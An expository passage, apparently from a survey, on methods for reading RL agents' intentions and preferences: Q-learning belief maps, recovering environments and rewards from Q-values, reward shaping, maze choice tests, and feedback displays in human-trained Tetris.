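Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a\*) − Q(s,a)]

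H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a\*) − H(s,a)]

Here α is the step size, s′ is the next situation, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value there. The term 1(s,a) is a table with a 1 in the entry for s and a, and zeros elsewhere. The two rules are the same except that the first adds up rewards and the second adds up visits.

Suppose every entry starts at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the agent plays "up, up" twice. After the first game, the Q-value of the winning second move is 1, but the Q-value of the opening move is 0. During the second game, the opening move's Q-value rises to 0.5. The opening move's belief map then has 0.75 for the opening move itself and 0.25 for the winning move. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the products gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is the Q-value.

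Yau and colleagues call a belief map consistent when this always works:

sum over all entries of H(s,a) × reward = Q(s,a)

They proved by induction that multiplying the map by the rewards and adding up gives the Q-value throughout training. Both tables start at zero, so the condition holds before training. Each update sets the new map to (1 − α) times the old map plus α times [1(s,a) + γH(s′,a\*)]. If the condition held before the update, multiplying the new map by the rewards and adding up gives (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a\*)], which is the new Q-value. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the situation and the action.

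In the two-move game, the map for "up" ends with one visit to the move that reaches A, and the map for "down" ends with one visit to the move that reaches D. The maps therefore distinguish two futures with the same Q-value. They don't show which first move the agent will make, since that depends on how it breaks ties.

Belief maps take much more memory than Q-values. The taxi task has 500 situations and six actions, so the agent needs 3,000 Q-values, while a full set of belief maps has nine million entries.

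### What the maps showed in blackjack

The blackjack agent could only hit (take another card) or stick (stop), and it drew from an endless deck. The researchers trained it for 500,000 hands. When it had a total of 10 and the dealer showed a 7, its map for hitting had a peak at 20, as expected, since tens and face cards all count as 10. The researchers took the map to mean that the agent intended to keep hitting until its total was high.

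Anyone who knows blackjack could have guessed that, but the maps were more useful for an agent trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The researchers compared this agent with a well-trained one on a hand where the player had 7 and the dealer showed a 5. The poorly trained agent's map for hitting gave more weight to going bust, which they thought explained why it stuck too early. One card can't take 7 over 21, so the extra weight must have come from hits later in the hand.

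They also compared the maps with forward simulation, which means playing many hands with the agent's policy and counting what happens. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, the researchers described a badly trained agent whose map had a hit on 15 always leading to 20. In the real game, only one card in 13 does that, and seven in 13 make the player bust. Because a simulation deals cards at the real odds, it would show this agent hitting and often losing, but not that its Q-value for hitting came from a run of lucky fives in training.

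In the published NeurIPS reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), one reviewer saw this mismatch between training data and the real game as the main advantage over simulation, but wanted evidence that it mattered in realistic cases because the researchers had constructed the example.

Q-learning distorts values even when the data are representative, because each update uses the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Later updates pass this excess back to earlier situations. *QSIM* (2026) gives the general argument for errors that average zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports substantial overestimation in some Atari video games by DQN, which combines Q-learning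 with a deep neural network. Its remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial fix. A consistent belief map doesn't correct the bias, since its entries must add up to the same inflated Q-value.

### What the maps showed in the taxi task

The taxi agent had to drive to a passenger, pick them up and take them to a destination. The researchers drew its belief map at several points along a trip. Early on, the map showed several possible routes overlapping, including the way out and the way back. As the trip went on, the map narrowed to the single shortest path.

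They also compared the maps for the best and second-best actions to show what the agent expected to change if it chose differently. At one point the Q-value was 7.71 for driving east and 7.08 for driving south, and the maps showed two separate routes. Yau and colleagues call these routes equally good and present them as a real example of value ambiguity. But if the routes are equally good, their Q-values should be equal, so at least one must be wrong. With the task's usual rewards (−1 for each step and 20 for the delivery) and γ at 0.9, a delivery in six steps is worth 7.71. The value for driving south was therefore probably still too low, perhaps because the agent had rarely tried it. The maps helped to show that the difference between the Q-values probably came from incomplete training, not a preference for one route.

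Another reviewer asked how anyone could check that the maps show intention, and suggested building an agent whose intention was known in advance or using a map to change an agent's behaviour. The researchers answered that their proof guarantees the maps are consistent with the Q-values. It does, but it covers only this numerical match. The agent never uses its belief map, so editing the map could not change its behaviour the way editing the plan changed the agent's route in the Sokoban experiment.

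A belief map also doesn't separate the agent's goal from what it passes on the way, since every square on the taxi's route receives weight. If the two warehouse robots had used Q-learning, both of their maps would have ended at the green door in the north wall, because belief maps record which futures went into a value during training, and those were the same for both robots.

### How far the impossibility claim reaches

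Yau and colleagues state their theorem for every task with more than one optimal policy, but their proof consists of the two-move game. A reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows only that explanations after the fact are not always possible. The researchers accepted this, replying that the theorem rules out a general method that is always correct, but that correct readings are sometimes possible.

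In the two-move game, an observer who had the rules and the full table of Q-values could follow the agent's best moves. After "up", the best second move is up, which leads to A. But the observer could not tell from the Q-values which of two tied moves the agent will choose or, when the tie comes later in the game, which ending a value is based on. Raising the reward at A from 2 to 2.2 would remove both uncertainties.

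Because a Q-value is a total, it also hides how likely each outcome is. If a win in blackjack counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a Q-value of −0.1 fits a hand that wins 45% of the time and loses 55%, but also one that draws 90% of the time and loses 10%. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, had agents predict each of the next several rewards separately, so that an observer can see when the agent expects a reward and how likely it is. They retrained existing DQN agents on Atari games to do this, with little effect on performance, so extra training can supply some of the missing information. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits a Q-value by time, and can predict when particular events will happen.

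The belief map's guarantee also doesn't extend to neural networks. Their random starting weights mean that the map and the Q-values don't match at the outset, so the proof by induction has no base case. The maps for deep networks looked plausible but blurrier. The researchers warn that such a map could lead someone to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and take unnecessary or harmful action. They consider the method best suited to tasks small enough for tables.

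### Recovering the environment from Q-values

A more recent result shows how much finished Q-values can contain. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from the equation that accurate Q-values satisfy:

Q(s,a) = average over next situations s′ of [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

Q-learning adjusts the Q-values to fit a given environment until the Bellman equation holds. P-learning instead keeps the Q-values, policy and rewards fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the equation holds. The resulting model describes where each action leads, as implied by the agent's Q-values.

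If chance plays no part, each action leads to only one next situation, so the method only has to find the situation whose r + γV equals the Q-value. This fails in the original two-move game because the opening move's Q-value of 2 matches the position after "up", the position after "down", ending A and ending D. It works if γ is 0.9 and the rewards at A, B, C and D are 2.2, 1.2, 1 and 1.9. Then r + γV is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 for the position after "up" and 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 for the position after "down", and no two situations share a value. The opening move "up" has a Q-value of 1.98, which matches only the position after "up", and from there an observer can follow the agent to A.

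Letcher and colleagues proved that in finite environments without chance, a single goal is enough for almost all reward functions, meaning that the method would fail with probability zero if the rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range. An exact tie like the one in Yau and colleagues' example is therefore a mathematical exception, but ties may be more common in practice because designers like round numbers and often reward only the goal. In a maze that rewards only the goal, as Letcher and colleagues point out, every square at the same distance from the goal has the same value.

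Near-ties also matter when Q-values are inaccurate. In the modified game, the closest two figures are 1.78 (for the start) and 1.71, so an error of about 0.04 in each could be enough to confuse them.

Random environments need more goals, and the researchers proved that Q-values for as many goals as there are situations are almost always enough to identify the environment. They also showed that in some random environments with as few as four situations, Q-values for a single goal can never identify the environment, even with every possible policy and discount factor. Blackjack is random and has only one reward function, so the single-goal theorem doesn't cover it. Recording a belief map during training may still be the better option there.

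In experiments, far fewer goals were often enough. In a small world of four connected rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when nothing was random. Four were enough when wind sometimes moved the agent, and 20 when it could teleport. The researchers also trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agents' Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at tasks the agents had never practised, such as reaching a particular speed.

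This result contradicts a broad reading of the impossibility claim. An observer who recovers the environment can run the agent's policy inside it and see the future its Q-values imply. The researchers also showed that a model can be recovered from inaccurate Q-values during training, so in principle a supervisor could inspect a checkpoint for errors like the lucky fives. They have not tested the method in very large environments, and it does not apply to agents that lack Q-values or observe only part of their environment's state.

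However, the recovered model describes the environment but leaves out the agent's goal. P-learning needs the rewards as an input. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the researchers trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The models they recovered from the two agents were nearly identical, and about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. It would not have been possible to tell from the models alone which agent was trained for speed.

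### Changing the values without changing the choices

Even perfectly accurate Q-values have another limit as evidence of preferences. It comes from the 1999 theorem on reward shaping, by Ng, Harada and Russell, that the two rooms illustrated earlier. The bonuses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is called the potential of s, add up over an episode to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

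The first part of each bracket cancels the second part of the next one. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to nothing in a task that never ends. In a task with episodes, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, it is enough to set the potential of every final situation to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. The best achievable values therefore change as follows, in the form given by Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*:

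V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

In the original two-move game, the starting position has a value of 2. If it has a potential of 5 and every other position has a potential of 0, either opening move adds a reward of −5, so the value of the start becomes 2 − 5 = −3. Moving up and moving down now both have a Q-value of −3, and the agent has the same reasons to choose between them as before. If their Q-values had been 2.2 and 1.9, they would have become −2.8 and −3.1, and the agent would still have gone up.

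Shaping can therefore flip the sign of a value, just as it reversed the ranking of the two rooms. It preserves only the differences between the values of actions in the same situation. In tests like those in Crafter, which compared the critic's estimates for situations with and without a diamond, a shaping bonus tied to visible diamonds could reverse the ordering without changing the best policy. A supervisor can undo this by adding the potential back to the values, but only if they know the potential.

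Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent whose Q-values start at the potentials Φ(s) makes the same updates as an agent that starts at zero and receives the shaping bonus. Two agents with tables of Q-values can therefore make the same choices throughout training while their values differ by Φ(s) at every step. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

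Shaping can also rescale the values. Adamczyk and colleagues used the agent's own current value estimate, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. According to their theorem, a constant of −0.5 would make every value converge to twice its original size without changing the best actions.

### Recovering the reward from behaviour

Shaping also limits what can be learned through inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much uncertainty about the reward remains with different kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a known environment.

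| Evidence | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Q-values | How the reward is divided among the possible results of an action, if the average is the same |
| Choices of an agent that takes better actions more often, but not always | The above, and any potential-based term |
| Choices of an agent that always acts optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Q-values are the most informative of the three. An observer who knows the environment can subtract γ times the average next value from Q(s,a), which leaves the average reward. In the shaped two-move game this gives −3 − 2 = −5, the reward the agent received for its first move. The agent would make the same choices with a reward of −5 or 0, so an observer couldn't tell from its behaviour which one it received. But an observer who recovered the −5 wouldn't know that the designer wanted the agent to reach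 A or D and had added the −5 for other reasons.

More data from the same environment doesn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that expert behaviour reveals the reward only up to a potential, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour doesn't determine the reward in states the expert never visits. Skalse and colleagues also assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Real behaviour may be even less informative, since people, for example, are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in exactly the assumed way.

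Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to find the best policy in the same environment, because the remaining candidate rewards usually lead to the same one. It can matter a great deal in a different environment. Suppose an action always leads to one room in training. The reward for reaching a different room by that action never affects any Q-value, so the inferred reward could be anything. This becomes a problem if the action leads to the different room after deployment. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that depend on where an action leads. The CoinRun levels had a similar gap, since none of them contained an end wall without a coin.

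They suggest combining evidence from several environments, because most kinds of evidence from a single environment leave similar questions unanswered. A reward function that explains an agent's choices in one environment may fail to explain them in another.

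## Maze agents: measuring preferences by offering choices

A simple way to combine evidence from several environments is to put two objects in front of an agent, record which one it goes to, and repeat the test with many different pairs. Brown and Young did this with 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Because the agent could have gone to either object, its choices show preferences in the strict sense. The test also requires no critic or access to the network's activity.

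### Two objects in a maze

The agents moved through mazes of eight by eight squares, with a new maze for every episode. In training, each maze contained one goal object, which could be any of 12 combinations of colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step that didn't reach it gave a reward of −0.1.

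An agent that always finds the red cross may be looking for red things, crosses, red crosses, or any object at all, and the training reward can't show which.

Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 goals, using PPO for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red and black goals, producing 96 more agents. For a later part of the study, they trained another 190 agents with more varied training histories, including mazes with a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

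The tests used 24 objects, because the researchers added green and two new shapes that had never been goals. That gives 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often 200 steps passed without it reaching either. They placed the agent and the objects at random, so an agent that always walked to the nearest object would have split its choices about evenly.

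### From choices to scores

A list of 276 results per agent is hard to read, so Brown and Young turned it into 24 scores with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

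Episodes in which the agent reached neither object also count, with "neither" treated as another competitor. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. A beats B in 60 of the 80 episodes that ended at one of them, or 75%. A also beats "neither" 75% of the time, and B ties with "neither". The researchers set the score of "neither" to zero, so here B would get 0 and A about 191. A negative score means the agent would usually leave the object alone.

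The scores make sense only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses higher-scoring options more often but not always, with odds that depend only on the difference in scores. For example, if an agent picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, it must pick A over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would break this condition, and nothing in training prevented that, since these agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

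To check, the researchers split each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three of them and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each pair of the fourth. They repeated this with each group as the test. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers left out near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. This is reasonable because even a perfectly indifferent agent's share would typically vary by about 5 points over 100 episodes.

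The agents' choices therefore fit a ranking fairly well, but this doesn't show what the ranking is based on. An agent that went to whichever object produced the strongest signal in the red channel of its image would choose just as consistently as one that recognised crosses.

### What the training history left behind

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a single feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. For instance, the score for "red" is the average for the six red shapes.

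Agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour, and the cross had the strongest effect of any feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Training on one feature could also make an agent value another feature more or less, even if it had never seen that feature as a goal.

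Values from the first stage persisted through the second. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then, for another 3 million steps, a red cross. It came to value crosses but still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. This pattern held on average across the two-stage agents, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up valuing red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages therefore made little difference unless the goals shared a feature.

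A supervisor who knew only an agent's latest reward would mispredict these preferences, because an agent last rewarded for reaching a red cross may go to a blue diamond when one is available.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

A forum post, *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, had earlier included a bet that there are systematic, quantitative relationships between how people train an agent and the values it learns. Brown and Young looked for such a relationship with a method they call latent policy gradients, which simulates training without the maze or the neural network, using just ten numbers, one for each colour and shape.

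In its simplest form, each number is the value of a feature, and the value of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The chance of reaching the goal when it is the only object in the maze is then

p = e^v / (e^v + 1)

where v is the goal's value and the 1 stands for "neither". Simulated training adjusts the ten numbers to raise p. It also includes a bonus for staying uncertain, weighted by a constant τ, which stops p from reaching 1. The two pressures balance when v equals 1/τ, so each stage of training pushes the goal's value towards that target. If τ is 0.25, the target is 4, and the agent reaches the goal in 98% of episodes.

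A table called the saliency matrix controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature spills over to others. The simplest choice is the identity matrix, which makes all features gain value equally fast, with no spillover. Each stage then calculates the difference between the goal's value and the target and splits it equally between the goal's two features.

Suppose all the values start at zero and the target is 4. Training on a red cross has to add 4, so red and cross each gain 2. When the agent moves on to a black cross, the value for cross already provides 2 of the required 4, so black and cross each gain 1.

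| Moment | Red | Black | Cross | Value of current goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| After retraining on a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In a maze with a red ring and a black ring, the red ring is worth 2 to this agent and the black ring 1, because the ring shape has a value of 0. The agent picks the red ring in e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%, of the episodes in which it reaches either ring. Across all episodes, it picks the red ring in 67%, the black ring in 24% and neither in 9%. An agent trained only on the black cross would have values of 2 for black and 0 for red, and would pick the black ring in 88% of the episodes in which it reaches either ring.

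The example reproduces what the researchers observed. Red keeps its value of 2 although the second stage never rewarded it. Cross rises to 3, while black reaches only 1, compared with 2 if there had been no first stage. The red cross is worth 5 and the black cross 4, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it was just trained on. Reversing the stages would give black 2 and red 1, and the agent would favour the black ring instead. If the goals had been a red cross and a black ring, all four features would have ended at 2 in either order.

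Geometrically, each stage is a projection. The combinations of values for which red plus cross equals 4 form a flat surface, and training moves the agent's values in a straight line to the nearest point on it. Retraining then moves them to the nearest point on the surface where black plus cross equals 4. Each stage changes the values only as much as necessary, so traces of the earlier stage remain.

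Brown and Young point out that this resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning. An animal that has learned to expect food after a bell learns little about a light that later comes on with the bell, because the bell, which corresponds to the cross here, already predicts the food.

### How the model did against its rivals

For the real agents, the researchers fitted the saliency matrix, τ and a common starting value, a total of 57 numbers for all 298 agents. Each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. The fitted τ was 0.698, so the target value was about 1.4, which corresponds to reaching a lone goal in about 81% of episodes.

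The fitted matrix matches the pattern of strong and weak features. If the starting value is set to zero for simplicity, training on a red cross puts about two-thirds of the gain on the cross and one-third on red. Training on a red diamond puts about 56% of the gain on red.

The researchers compared their model with simpler and more complicated versions. The loss in the table measures the gap between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes, and a perfect prediction scores 0. The last column gives the loss on two-stage agents for models fitted only to single-stage agents.

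| Model | What it assumes | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | As described above | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Simultaneous | The order of the stages doesn't matter | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Quadratic | Pairs of features can have a value of their own, but nothing spills over | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| Diagonal | Nothing spills over between features | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Memoryless | Only the last stage matters | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
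| Random | All three outcomes are equally likely | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

No model that adds up feature values could have scored below 0.1247 on all agents, even with a separate set of values fitted to each agent's choices. The full model therefore achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over random guessing without being fitted to each agent's choices separately. The memoryless model did worst apart from random guessing, which supports the finding that early values persist.

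In the example, the simultaneous model, which treats both goals as trained at once, would give red and black the same value, 1.33, and predict that the agent chooses between the rings at 50–50, not 73–27. Yet on the full data its loss was only 0.0021 higher, and on held-out training histories the difference was smaller than the standard error. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

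The choice of goals may be part of the reason. Among the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had two goals with no feature in common, and eight trained on the same goal twice. The order of the goals could matter for only the other 40. The full model's larger lead in the last column suggests that knowing the order still helps with predictions about a kind of training that the model hasn't seen.

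The full model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, partly because it was good at predicting when agents would reach neither object. When the researchers set aside the "neither" outcome and compared only the two objects, its accuracy fell to 79.03%, versus 71.69% for the memoryless model.

These results come from a narrow set of experiments. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, using one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze. They argue that the many symmetrical histories partly substitute for extra seeds, but AlphaZero's opening preferences differed between training runs. The stronger effect of shape than colour is probably specific to this type of image network. No agent was trained in more than two stages. Adding up feature values suits a world in which every object has one colour and one shape, but may fail where goals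 don't divide so neatly into features.

### Testing at every checkpoint

Brown and Young tested their agents only after training, but the method doesn't seem to require this. A supervisor could load each checkpoint, run the same pairs without updating the network, and plot the 24 scores beside the reward curve. This is an inference from the method, and the study provides no evidence on how the scores would behave during training.

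There is some evidence that what an agent heads for can change abruptly. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find cheese in an open square room. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The room was small enough that the researchers could examine the agent's move probabilities for all 14,520 combinations of agent and cheese positions at each checkpoint.

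In a typical run, the agent first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner by a shortest path, collecting the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Each phase lasted a long time, and the transitions between them were quick. If training had stopped after about 2,000 updates, the agent would have gone to the corner. In some settings, the agent skipped the middle phase.

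The reward rose at each change, so a supervisor would have seen from the reward curve that something had happened, but not that the agent was now heading for the corner. Elliott and colleagues trained without a critic, so there were no value estimates either. Offering the agent a choice between cheese and corner would have shown its preference at any checkpoint.

Choice tests are easier to reuse during training than probes and features, which researchers have to refit as the network changes. Researchers can offer every checkpoint the same two objects. Early scores would still be hard to interpret. If an agent early in training reaches A in six of 100 episodes, B in two and neither in 92, its measured preference for A rests on eight episodes and has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A low score might also mean that the agent can't find its way through a maze yet.

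The other difficulty is the amount of computation. A full set of tests takes 27,600 episodes per agent. At up to 200 steps each, they could take 5.5 million steps, more than an entire training stage. Most episodes should end sooner, though, and the network doesn't have to learn from them. Running the full set at 30 checkpoints would take 828,000 episodes.

A supervisor could probably test far fewer pairs because the agent's choices fit a ranking. Testing each object against four others takes 48 pairs. At 20 episodes per pair, that is 960 episodes and at most 192,000 steps, or about 6% of a training stage. The scores would be rougher, and the supervisor would have to assume that the ranking was as consistent halfway through training as it was at the end.

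For learning an agent's reward function from a small number of experiments, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recommends choosing the environments that rule out the most remaining candidates. In the mazes, this would mean running few episodes on pairs whose outcome is already clear and more on pairs that separate rival explanations, such as a red ring against a black cross.

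### Measuring strength by the length of the detour

An agent that picks the red ring 73% of the time might go for red unless black is much closer, or it might ignore distance and pick red at random 73% of the time. The scores don't distinguish the two because they average over mazes with different distances.

Researchers discussing Udell's *Team Shard Status Report* (2022) described a way to test which goals an agent cares about. The experimenter places two possible goals so that going to one is a detour on the way to the other, then moves one of them closer or further away. If the agent accepts a longer walk to reach an object, it must care about that object to some degree. An agent that never makes a detour for an object probably doesn't care about it at all.

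*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a measured detour test. It studied one of Langosco's maze agents, which had always found cheese near the top right corner in training. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and looked at 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so that is how often always predicting "cheese" would be right. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, and the agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was further away.

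In a pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, a longer path to the cheese made the agent far less likely to choose the cheese. Straight-line distance also seemed to matter between mazes with the same number of steps to the cheese. An agent that weighed rewards against time would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

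This makes it hard to calculate from a detour how much more an agent values one object than another. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a red ring and a black ring when the red one is five steps further away. If it discounts future reward with γ = 0.95, and we ignore other penalties, it values red 1/0.95⁵, or about 1.29, times as much as black. With γ = 0.99, the ratio is only 1.05. If the agent doesn't weigh steps this way, neither ratio means much. An experimenter can still use detour length to rank one agent's preferences, as long as they vary path length and straight-line distance separately.

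Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for what drove the choice, and found 11 groups of activations that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. These edits changed where the agent was trying to go, whereas the Sokoban edits had changed an agent's route to its goal. The maze edits worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner.

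### Options nobody offered

Like the chess probes and the Crafter tests, a choice test covers only what the experimenter thinks to include. Brown and Young's mazes offered coloured shapes, so their scores don't measure a preference for a corner, a direction or a stretch of wall. If one of their agents had learned to run right, like the CoinRun agent, it would have been scored as often reaching neither object. Replays of the "neither" episodes are therefore a sensible place to look for goals the experimenter didn't anticipate. Mini and colleagues found mazes in which their agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

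Even when a maze offers the right option, the agent's choice may not show why it took that option. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent trained on Heist, a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The researcher then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one key or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time. It might have come to want blue keys for themselves or been following a routine that begins with the blue key.

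Activity inside the network suggests that the agent was following the routine. The average activity in some parts of the network rose each time the agent collected something. When the researcher added a constant to one layer's activity, which made it resemble a later stage of the game, the agent went for the green key in 94% of trials. Its choice thus seems to depend on the stage of the game that the network's activity represents, and a test run only at the start of an episode would miss this. The researcher saved 60 checkpoints but took most of the results from one, so the results don't show when the routine formed.

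Some preferences can't be measured by offering choices. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* discusses questions that are too difficult for people to evaluate, such as whether a complicated piece of code is correct. An experimenter could let an agent choose between writing correct code and writing code that only looks correct, but couldn't record its choice if people can't tell the two apart.

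The remaining option is to extrapolate from the situations that can be staged. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares this with judging a car from a few test drives, which works because the car will behave similarly on other roads. The same can't be assumed of current AI models. The maze agents are a partial exception, since scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted choices between others, but all the pairs were drawn from the same 24 objects and offered in the same kind of maze.

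*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, so under that assumption more choice tests of the same kind could not narrow them.

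## Tetris and robot learners: showing a learner's state to its trainer

In most of the cases so far, researchers studied an agent without affecting what it learned. But when the person watching also supplies the reward, a display of the agent's state can change the rewards they give, and so make the training better or worse. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, tested two such displays on people who trained an agent to play Tetris by pressing keys to approve or disapprove of its moves.

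### Learning from approval

The Tetris agent learned with TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER has no programmed reward. A person watches the agent play and presses one key for +1 or another for −1, pressing repeatedly to strengthen the signal. The program credits each press to the agent's recent moves, allowing for the time people take to react. From these signals the agent learns a function Ĥ(s,a), which predicts the reward the person will give for action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Learning pauses when the person presses nothing.

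Ĥ resembles a Q-value with γ = 0, since it predicts only the reward for the current move. An agent that ignores future rewards would usually do badly, but here the trainer considers the later effects of each move. A trainer who sees a piece cover a hole can disapprove immediately, without waiting for the hole to prevent lines from being cleared. Ĥ therefore predicts the trainer's approval, and it reflects the game score only as far as the trainer's judgements do.

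In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall onto a stack. Completed rows disappear, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. Li and colleagues' agent chose only where each piece should land. It evaluated each placement by the resulting changes in 46 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes.

### Two bar graphs

The researchers made two versions of the training screen with a bar graph above the board. In the first, each bar showed how uncertain the agent was about placing one piece:

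U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current situation to the three most similar situations in which the trainer had given feedback. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two situations' features.

Suppose the three distances are 100, 200 and 300, which gives an uncertainty of 55 + 60 + 45 = 160. If the trainer presses a key, the current situation joins the list at a distance of 0. The three distances become 0, 100 and 200, and the bar drops to 60.

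The bar drops by the same amount whichever key the trainer presses. The formula measures how much of the game the feedback has covered, not whether the feedback was right or the agent's predictions are accurate. Li and colleagues chose this simple measure because they expected it to get as much feedback as possible from trainers.

The second graph had one bar for each game, showing how many lines the agent had cleared. A control group saw no graph.

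### More feedback, but not better agents

The researchers recruited 70 people online and dropped 19 who never started or who trained several agents by mistake. The remaining 51 could train their agent as often as they liked for seven days. The table gives moves and feedback as multiples of the control group's average.

| Group | People | Moves trained | Feedback given | Lines cleared per game by the final agent |
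|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | 1 | 1 | 926.5 |
| Performance graph | 16 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty graph | 19 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 645.1 |

Both graphs led people to train for longer and give more feedback. All four increases in the table were statistically significant except the uncertainty group's increase in moves (p = 0.076). Compared with the control group, people who saw the performance graph let the agent play much more but gave less feedback per move, while people who saw the uncertainty graph gave more feedback per move.

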